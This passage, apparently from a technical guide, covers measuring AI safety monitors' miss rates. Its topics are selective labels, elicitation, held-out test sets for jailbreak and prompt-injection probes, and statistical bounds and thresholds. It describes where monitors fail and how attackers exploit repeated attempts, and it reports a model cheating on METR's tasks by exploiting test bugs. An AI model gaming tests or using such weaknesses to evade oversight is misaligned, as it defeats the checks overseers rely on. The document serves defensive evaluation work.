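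Begg and Greenes's correction doesn't help here because it assumes that only recorded information affects who gets a label. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded influences leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. There may also be no labels to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the cases people find easiest to judge dangerous may never appear in the labelled data, since everyone makes the same decision about them.

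Without further assumptions, we can often narrow the rate only to a range. Of the 100 defendants, 6 are known to have failed to return and nobody knows whether the 40 in jail would have, so the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers when the decision maker saw more than the records contain. Its methods give a single answer if labels are missing at random among cases with the same recorded information, and if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.

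#### Which dangers get a label

The direction of the bias depends on whether people are more likely to label a caught danger or a missed one. Let m be the true miss rate, a the share of missed dangers that get a label and b the share of caught dangers that do. Then

**measured miss rate = m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b).**

The measured miss rate is too low when a is less than b, and too high when a is greater. If reviewers check only flagged requests, a is zero. Some operators block flagged requests without examining them and learn about danger only from reports of harm, so b is zero and the measured miss rate is 100%. If reviewers instead confirm 30 of the 80 dangerous requests that the monitor caught, and complaints reveal 15 of the 20 that it missed, the measured miss rate is 15 in 45, or 33%, when the true rate is 20%. Recording why someone checked each case makes it much easier to tell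 whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

### Tests that draw out less than users will

Developers also test what an AI model can do, for example whether it could carry out a long cyberattack without help. The result depends on *elicitation*, which means getting the model's best performance through better instructions, tools, more time or more attempts. Too little elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools or other support often succeed with better elicitation.

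Users may also put more effort than testers into drawing out a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which the developer accepts that others may put "significantly more effort" into elicitation, and that evaluations should therefore be conservative. The assessment gives the developer only 50% on this point because the developer never justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

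A test by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

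| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a company would release a model only if its horizon were below 40 hours (an invented limit, not METR's). Counting cheating as failure would allow the release, while either of the other choices would block it. If the company is using the horizon to rule out danger, the cautious choice is to count cheating as success, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. If it instead wants to show that the model is competent enough to check safety-critical code, the cautious choice is to count cheating as failure.

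A cautious figure that counts cheating as success isn't necessarily accurate, because a model that finds the expected answer in hidden files hasn't shown that it could have worked the answer out. Discarding these attempts can also bias the result. It left METR without data on several informative long tasks, and because the tasks on which a model cheats are not a random sample, it creates a selective-labels problem inside the test.

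METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This seems a reasonable fallback, but the conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

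The best sign of under-elicitation is a score that keeps rising as testers add effort. If doubling the time limit or adding a tool still produces more successes, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes some routine checks. The team first uses a small set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix spurious failures. It then runs each task in the main set six times, and checks whether the model had a large enough text budget and whether it cheated.

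Capability tests can also overstate what a model will do in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. METR also thinks it probably overestimates how long experts take, which would make its measured time horizons too long. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the overstatement is very large. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can finish a task much faster. The 16-minute figure also includes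 Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His comparison is still a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of ordinary office work.

It is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Employees have to do the tasks their jobs require, whereas someone misusing a model can choose tasks that suit it and keep trying until one works. For chemical and biological weapons, it is unclear whether evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One reason is that evaluations generally test AI tools one at a time, although a real project might combine several.

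### People who search for misses

A miss rate describes one attempt, but a person who wants a dangerous request to get through can make many. If a monitor misses each attempt with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

**1 − (1 − m)^k.**

With a miss rate of 5%, this is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50.

Real attempts are rarely independent. METR's results for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, show how uneven repeated trials can be, though they concern success at tasks rather than getting past a monitor. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A monitor could be uneven in the same way. Suppose that, for one harmful goal in ten, each attempt has a 50% chance of getting through, and that for the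 other nine no attempt ever does. The average miss rate is still 5%, but repetition helps much less:

| Attempts | Every attempt has a 5% chance | One goal in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

When people repeat themselves, the formula that treats attempts as independent can greatly overstate the danger. But people also learn from refusals, switch to goals that the monitor handles badly and tell others what worked, and the formula includes none of this. Suppose 100 people each send one dangerous request and 5 get through. One of the five then shares the request with 900 others, who each send an exact copy. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same text, it clears all 900 copies. It has then missed 905 of 1,000 dangerous requests, so its miss rate has risen from 5% to 90.5% without any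 change to the monitor.

People who deliberately search for a model's errors can also make rare ones common. A test of 500 cases will probably include no requests of a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 of ordinary use, but someone who discovers that the model fails on those requests may send nothing else.

An operator can make searching harder because failed attempts leave a record. If the operator closes an account after its third flagged request, a person with a 5% chance per attempt has only a 14% chance of getting anything through before that happens. This works only if people can't easily open new accounts, and it will shut out some harmless users after false alarms. Many similar requests from one account are a warning sign of searching, as is a higher miss rate on people's later attempts than on their first. Measuring that difference requires labels for cleared requests.

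Searching for cases that a model misses matters only when somebody benefits from a miss. Bacteria in Toronto's lake water can't exploit the beach model's errors, so repeated use of the model doesn't create this pressure. Where people do search, a test built only from their successful attempts will overstate the ordinary miss rate. If hired testers make 1,000 dangerous attempts and hand over only the 50 that the monitor missed, its miss rate on those 50 is 100%, though it missed only 5% of all the attempts. The developer should ask the testers for the failed attempts as well.

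## Build a test set that differs from the training data as real use will

A developer with a large pool of labelled requests usually sets aside a random fifth of them for testing. The monitor hasn't seen those requests before, but they come from the same collections as its training requests and share their authors, formats and labelling rules. Requests from real users will come from other sources, so the monitor can perform very differently in use than it did on the test set.

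A better test keeps whole groups of requests out of training. The procedure has five steps:

1. List how real use will differ from the training data: in the source of the requests, their date, the people who send them, their length, their language and the senders' intentions.
2. For each difference that matters, keep at least one whole group out of training.
3. Remove test cases that are near-copies of training cases.
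4. Fix the model and its decision threshold before running the final test.
5. Report the miss rate and the false alarm rate for every group, including the worst, as well as the average.

### Leaving out one source at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the split between training and test data matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The attacks include plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads during a task, such as an email). Each probe is a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations.

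For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin divided the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. For *leave-one-dataset-out testing*, he trained a probe on every dataset but one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this until each dataset had been the missing one. (He merged two similar datasets first, so there were 17 rounds.)

| Language model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
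|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.) For Llama, the chance that a random safe prompt scores higher than a random attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets have official test sets, but testing on them didn't reveal the problem. The AUROC was 0.997 because these test sets come from the same sources as the training prompts.

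Two details of the method could bias the gap. Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by comparing results on the left-out datasets, which slightly inflates those results and so narrows the gap. The left-out AUROC also ranks prompts scored by 17 separately trained probes against each other. Those scores may not be on quite the same scale, which could lower the AUROC and widen the gap.

AUROC doesn't show which kind of error grew, but some of the datasets do because they contain only attacks or only safe prompts. Mosscap consists entirely of attempts to extract a password. The Llama probe missed 0.5% of its attacks when other Mosscap prompts were in the training data and 20.6% when none were. On Enron, a collection of ordinary emails, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. (The two figures in each pair come from different samples of the dataset.)

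Results also varied enormously from one source to another. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe had these miss rates on the six all-attack datasets, each left out in turn:

| Left-out dataset | Type of attack | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 1% |
| AdvBench | plain harmful requests | 9% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 21% |
| LLMail | instructions hidden in emails | 29% |
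| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 44% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with added context | 57% |

Together, the probes missed about 25% of these attacks and flagged 7% of the prompts in the all-safe datasets. At a false alarm rate of only 0.4%, the probe missed 54% of harmful requests and about 80% of both jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails and documents, despite an AUROC of 0.912. A good result on one source also didn't carry over to other language models. The probe caught 99% of InjecAgent's attacks when applied to Llama-3.1-8B, but none when applied to Qwen-3.5-2B.

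### How a classifier learns the source instead of the danger

Suppose all the attacks in a training set are one-line attempts to extract a password, and all the safe prompts are office emails. A classifier can separate them perfectly by checking for a subject line. This is *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a feature that matches the right answer in the training data but has little to do with it elsewhere. A random split can't expose the shortcut because it works just as well on the test prompts.

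In use, the shortcut can make the classifier miss an attack that looks like it came from the source of the safe examples, or flag a harmless case that looks like it came from the source of the attacks. For example, the classifier clears an attack hidden in an email because the email has a subject line, and it flags a harmless one-line question about passwords because the question has none.

In Fomin's benchmark, 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. By a rough calculation from the published class shares, always predicting the more common class in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. A second classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 options. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, which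 still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with safe prompts.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that ideally each represent one concept. He counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier fell by more than half when some dataset was left out. By that test, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. With other reasonable cut-offs, Llama's share ranged from 14% to 56%. Deleting the 14 features barely changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

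Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, training the probe so that a second classifier could not tell the datasets apart, and deleting the information that identifies a dataset. The overall effect ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to closing the gap. He did not tune them exhaustively, and a better version of one may exist.

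In the remedy that did worst, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Detection of LLMail's attacks rose by 21 points, as one would expect if the probe had been passing them as safe because they looked like ordinary emails, but detection of InjecAgent's attacks fell by 34 points. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Deleting information that identifies a source therefore also seems to delete some of the information that identifies danger, which helps explain why the problem is hard.

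### Choosing the groups to hold out

Besides source, a developer can test the other differences on the list. To test the effect of time, they can train on requests from before a certain date and test on later ones. To test a new population, they can leave every request from some customers or products out of the training data and test on those. To test intention, they need both harmless requests that look dangerous and dangerous requests that look harmless.

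Kramár and colleagues planned the tests of their Gemini probes this way. The ordinary traffic in their training data came from one Google product, and the traffic for choosing the threshold and for the final test came from another. The team chose the threshold on prompts that weren't about coding and tested it on prompts that were. Some groups appeared only in the final test, including prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives the results for three probes, with "tuning" meaning the data used to choose the threshold:

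| Test group | In training | In tuning | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rates** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | yes | no | 63% | 36% | 26% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | no | no | 99% | 88% | 3% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by an AI model | no | no | 48% | 43% | 42% |
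| **False alarm rates** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | no | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The first two probes detect short attacks tolerably well but very few long ones. The linear probe scores every token and takes the average. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still does poorly on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe this problem as too many false alarms, but their results show no false alarms and a miss rate of 88%.

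One probe scored each prompt by its highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. It caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts, because a prompt with 900,000 tokens is likely to contain a harmless one with a high score. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window, which reduces the effect of a single odd token. The team also tried training an attention probe on long prompts. It worked as well as the selected probe, missing 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources.

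Better handling of long prompts did little to help with other differences between the training and test data. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, almost as many as the attention probe. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over a conversation, perhaps because only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were of that kind.

The team compares methods by a weighted average of their error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. That average would have hidden the attention probe's failure on long prompts. The probe's average error was 3.5%, slightly better than the 3.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model the team also tested as a classifier. Someone choosing between the two by this average would have picked the probe, even though it missed 88% of long attacks.

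### Removing near-copies

A held-out group is not a useful test if copies of its cases are in the training data. The Gemini team made its long attacks by inserting short harmful requests into large amounts of code. It found that 1,711 of the 2,147 attacks contained a request that was also in the training data, and it excluded those 1,711 from the test. Comparing whole prompts might not have revealed the overlap, because almost all of the text was different. A developer who creates variants of requests should split the original requests into training and test sets before making the variants.

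Exclusions can make a test much smaller than its listed size. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but the published miss rates are consistent with a test of 231, of which the selected probe missed 7. Counting variants of the same attack also makes a test look larger than it is. The 17,108 known-jailbreak prompts are all versions of at most 918 short attacks, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate attacks would.

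Leaving out a whole dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them shared between datasets that contain only safe prompts. The false alarm rates on left-out safe datasets may therefore be too low. No attack appeared in two datasets, so exact copies don't affect the miss rates.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report an overlap that may matter more. Their product is a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It missed only 4 of 4,417 prompt injections in Russian, but at least 27.1% of those prompts overlapped its training data. Removing the overlapping prompts would hardly change the miss rate, even if all four misses remained. However, the guard missed 12% of the same attacks in English, while a larger rival missed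 about 10% in English and 9% in Russian. The guard's training favoured Russian, which could explain some of the difference between its two miss rates, but so could training prompts that resembled the test prompts without quite matching them.

### Fixing every choice before the final test

Developers make many choices after the first round of training, and each one that depends on the test data makes the result look better than it should. The decision threshold is the most obvious example. In Fomin's study, the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some left-out datasets to 0.73 on another. Part of that range comes from F1 itself, because flagging almost everything produces a high F1 when 95% of a dataset is malicious. But picking the best threshold for each left-out source requires labels that nobody will have when a new source appears, so the threshold has to come from other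 data, as it did in the Gemini study.

Another choice is the *random seed*, the number that determines a probe's starting values. Two probes that differ only in their seed can make noticeably different errors. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on the tuning data.

The winning score on the tuning data is partly luck, as it is for the best of 20 monitors tested on the same attacks, so it is too high to report. Luck inflates the score less here than it would for monitors that make mistakes independently, because probes trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes.

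A separate test set solves this problem, provided it plays no part in the choice. For one of the ten designs in the Gemini study, the median seed had a weighted error of 3.1% on the test data, the seed chosen on the tuning data had 2.5%, and the seed that did best on the test data had 1.9%. The figure to report is 2.5%, because the seed with 1.9% could be identified only by using the test data, though some of its further improvement may be real. Across all the designs, choosing a seed on the tuning data reduced the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 0.3 at the median, but it made the error slightly worse for one design.

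Test data can also influence a design less directly. The Gemini team invented new probes using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The score included errors on some long prompts, although the team otherwise kept long prompts for the final test. The resulting probes also did well on different data with a different language model, which the team takes as a sign that the contamination was not serious. That is reasonable evidence that the designs are good, but the probes' error rates on long prompts still don't come from an independent test. The team's decision to change its error weights after seeing high miss rates creates a milder form of the same problem.

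Three of Oblakov and colleagues' four internal test sets influenced decisions during development. They reserved the fourth, with 156 requests and 156 replies, and scored it once, after the model was final. All 156 requests are attacks, so they can be used to check the guard's miss rate on requests but not its false alarm rate. A reserved set needs both attacks and harmless cases to check both rates.

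### Separating missed attacks from false alarms

Studies of generalisation often report a single drop in accuracy, which can combine more missed dangers with more false alarms. Only the missed dangers are fail-dangerous. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. Readers can separate the two kinds of error using the paper's results table.

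They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, with at most 500 prompts from each, using seven language models. Then they tested the probes on three datasets that played no part in training:

| New dataset | Contents | Error rate | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | harmless | 5–21% false alarms | 4–21 |
| HarmBench | harmful | 70–100% missed | 69–99 |
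| AdvBench | harmful | 57–99.6% missed | 56–99 |

Most of the drop in performance therefore came from missed harmful prompts. The design is close to a worst case because each class came from a single source, so the training data gave the probes no way to tell harmful prompts from prompts in the harmful dataset's style. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench's attacks, while Wang and colleagues' probes for the same Llama model caught 15% or 42%. More varied training data probably explains much of the difference, although Fomin's data also included HarmBench, which resembles AdvBench.

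In two further experiments, Wang and colleagues tested the probes only on harmless text. In the first, a language model replaced the harmful words in attack prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making "a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these sentences. When the language model also rephrased them, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes seem to have learned the style of the harmful datasets, though some of the effect may come from the oddness of sentences about making "a bread". In the second experiment, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. These results are good evidence of shortcut learning, but they don't show that the probes miss attacks.

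Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts, of which 135 were labelled harmful and 10 harmless. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, at most 10 of them harmless, so it missed between 64% and 71% of the harmful ones. The overall figures imply that it missed about 10% of the harmful public prompts, so this fall in accuracy also came mostly from missing more harmful prompts.

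Developers should compare guards' miss rates on new prompts at the same false alarm rate. Young suggests choosing guards mainly by how little their scores fall on new prompts, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to those miss rates, since a guard that decided by tossing a coin would show no fall at all. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, but it started from 56.2% and flagged 34% of all the harmless prompts in the study, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

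### Are held-out sources a fair test?

A drop in performance on data from a new source doesn't prove that a monitor will do equally badly in use. The new data may be unusually hard, or its labels may follow an odd definition of "harmful".

Young's prompts are open to both objections. He wrote them to get past guards, and he acknowledges this may have biased them towards attacks he expected to succeed. In one published example, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Many operators would want a monitor to let that through. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with each other, but an operator might still disagree with them. The 64% to 71% is therefore weak evidence of how often the guard misses ordinary attacks. Young suspects the score fell because public test prompts had leaked into the guards' training data, but says he can't prove it.

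The objection is weaker for the other studies. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmful, so those prompts were neither especially hard nor strangely labelled. The models' training data may have included these public datasets, but the probes used activations from the same models and still missed most of the attacks.

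In Fomin's study, the probes did well on most of the same sources once they had trained on other prompts from them, so the prompts weren't simply too hard. Odd labels could still explain the errors on held-out sources, because a probe can learn a dataset's labelling rules from examples in that dataset but not from other datasets. To check, a developer can sample the errors on each held-out source, hide the original labels, and ask experts to relabel the prompts by the operator's own definition of danger. If the experts agree with the monitor on most of them, the source's labels were the problem.

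A held-out source can also be too easy a test if a similar source stays in the training data. When Fomin left out either AdvBench or HarmBench, which are similar, accuracy on their harmful requests was 71%. When he left out both, it fell to 45%. Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing can overstate or understate performance, depending on how the chosen datasets compare with real traffic.

The miss rate in use depends on how common each group of attacks is, so a simple average over held-out groups doesn't predict it. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attacks in one group and 60% in another. If nine attacks in ten resemble the first group, it will miss 10.5% overall, and if only half do, it will miss 32.5%. An operator who doesn't know the mix should calculate the rate for several plausible ones. Attackers who search for weaknesses can shift the mix towards the worst group, so the operator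 should also ask whether a 60% miss rate would be tolerable if most attacks came to resemble that group.

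## Bound the miss rate and fix the threshold from a finite test

In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 7 of 231 attacks hidden in very long prompts, or 3%. Another 231 attacks from the same source could easily have produced 4 misses or 11, so the true miss rate may be well above 3%. The 95% upper bound is 5.6%, so the result doesn't quite rule out a miss rate above an operator's ceiling of 5%.

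### An upper bound on the miss rate

Suppose a monitor with a fixed threshold has a true miss rate of m, and a developer tests it on n independent dangerous cases. The chance of seeing k misses or fewer is

P(at most k misses) = Σ C(n, j) × m^j × (1 − m)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. This chance falls as m rises. A developer who has seen k misses can therefore raise m until the chance drops to 5%. The value of m at that point is the *one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound*, here called U. If the true rate were higher than U, so few misses would occur less than 5% of the time.

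The 95% is how often the method works. Whatever the true miss rate is, the bound falls below it only when the test produces unusually few misses, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

With no misses, the sum reduces to (1 − U)^n = 0.05, so the number of cases needed to show that the miss rate is below a limit L is

**n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L), rounded up.**

| Limit on the miss rate | Dangerous cases needed, with no misses |
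|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a test of n cases produces no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. Anyone who claims a much lower rate from the same test is extrapolating.

Only dangerous cases count towards n. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer would have to label about 3 million random requests to find 299 dangerous ones. Most developers collect attacks instead, so the bound applies only to attacks like the ones they collected.

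A test that allows no misses also fails many good monitors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss (0.995^299). To have a 90% chance of passing, a monitor needs a true miss rate of about 0.035%, which is 28 times lower than the limit. Larger tests that allow some misses are fairer to good monitors:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a monitor with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
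|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test. Extending the test from 299 cases to 473 after seeing a miss gives the monitor two chances to pass. Starting again with fresh cases after each failure is worse. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

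### Why variants of one attack don't count separately

Suppose a developer writes 30 attacks, has a language model word each one in ten ways, and finds that the monitor catches all 300 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1%. But if the monitor always gives the ten wordings of an attack the same verdict, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

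The effective sample size is usually between 30, the number of original attacks, and 300, the number of prompts. A common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of variants per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts count as about 55 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of roughly 5% on the miss rate. A test without misses gives no information about ρ because every result is the same, so a cautious developer should use 30 as the sample size.

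The simplest solution is to test one randomly chosen variant of each attack. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) similarly keeps only one document per search query when testing whether models can filter out irrelevant documents, so that documents for the same query don't count as separate cases.

The developer could also keep all the variants and count an attack as missed if any of its wordings gets through. The bound then applies to the share of attacks that succeed within ten rewordings, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

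Attacks that share an author or a technique raise a similar problem. If five testers wrote all 299 attacks, the result may hold fairly well for new attacks by those five testers but poorly for attacks by anyone else.

### A threshold from 199 dangerous cases

The bound assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before the test. The developer usually chooses the threshold using a calibration set, and can use the same mathematics to do so.

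Suppose the calibration set contains 199 dangerous cases. The developer sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and the monitor flags every new case that scores at or above the r-th lowest. If a new dangerous case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it when it lands in one of the r places below the threshold, so

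**expected miss rate = r / (n + 1).**

Flagging everything at or above the tenth-lowest score therefore gives an expected miss rate of 10/200, or 5%.

That 5% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the developer has only one. The true miss rate exceeds 5% if fewer than ten of the 199 scores fall within the lowest 5% of all dangerous scores. The number that do has a binomial distribution with a mean of 9.95, so this happens 46% of the time. A lower threshold reduces the risk:

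| Threshold | Expected miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth-lowest score | 5.0% | 46% |
| Sixth-lowest | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Fifth-lowest | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Lowest | 0.5% | 0.004% |

The fifth-lowest score is the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate to at most 5% with at least 95% confidence. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) proves the general rule. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that if the lowest score among the dangerous calibration cases doesn't meet the required confidence, no higher score will. With fewer than 59 dangerous cases, no calibration score can give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

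The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. It doesn't make a poor model useful, though. If dangerous and safe cases get similar scores, the fifth-lowest dangerous score will be so low that the monitor flags nearly everything.

The ceiling on the miss rate also holds when prevalence changes, as long as dangerous cases still look the same. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with a 5% limit on the more serious error. When the class that needs protection is half as common as the other, the threshold that minimises total errors results in a serious error rate of 25.7%. A threshold set from the protected class alone keeps that rate at 5%.

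Wrong labels can raise or lower the threshold. If some of the 199 "dangerous" cases are really harmless, they tend to have the lowest scores and so lower the threshold. The monitor then misses fewer dangerous cases than the developer planned but raises more false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this excessive caution.

Developers should not make the correction by inspecting the lowest-scoring cases and discarding the doubtful ones. If they discard the five lowest as mislabelled when those were genuine attacks, the fifth-lowest remaining score is the tenth-lowest of the original 199. The chance that the miss rate exceeds the 5% ceiling then rises from 2.7% to 46%. A reviewer should check the labels of all 199 cases without seeing the scores.

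#### The "zero-miss" threshold

One option is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful case, so that the monitor flags all of them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use this threshold, which they call "pessimistic", to get perfect recall on their evaluation set for three classifiers of toxic text.

Recall is perfect only on the harmful cases the developer already has. With 100 of them, a new harmful case has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all the others, so the expected miss rate is about 1%, with a 95% upper bound of 3%. If another 100 harmful cases arrive from the same source, the monitor has an even chance of missing at least one, because the lowest of the 200 scores is equally likely to be in either batch. With 1,000 new harmful cases, the chance of no misses is 1 in 11.

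Kezins and colleagues looked for gaps differently, by drawing boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of 10,000 harmful prompts and calculating whether any point in a box would score below the threshold. They found such a point in every configuration, even at the pessimistic threshold. They couldn't convert these points back into text, so it is unclear whether any real prompt would produce one.

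### Conformal risk control

The ranking argument comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. In its basic form, it limits how often a prediction is wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to errors that come in degrees. An AI agent's transcript might contain ten harmful steps of which a monitor finds seven, for a loss of 0.3. The method works like this:

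1. Choose a loss that lies between 0 and some maximum B and never increases as the threshold falls. For the share of harmful steps missed, B is 1.
2. At each possible threshold, calculate the average loss R over the n calibration cases.
3. Add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, which changes the average to (nR + B) / (n + 1).
4. Use the highest threshold at which this new average is no more than the target α. If there isn't one, flag everything.

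To see why this works, suppose the developer could include the next case in the calibration set and choose a threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next case's expected loss would also be at most α. The developer doesn't know the next case's loss, so they use the worst possible loss instead. This never raises the threshold, and a lower threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

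For a monitor that either catches or misses each case, the condition is (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 199 cases and a target of α = 5%, this allows up to nine misses, so the threshold is again the tenth-lowest score.

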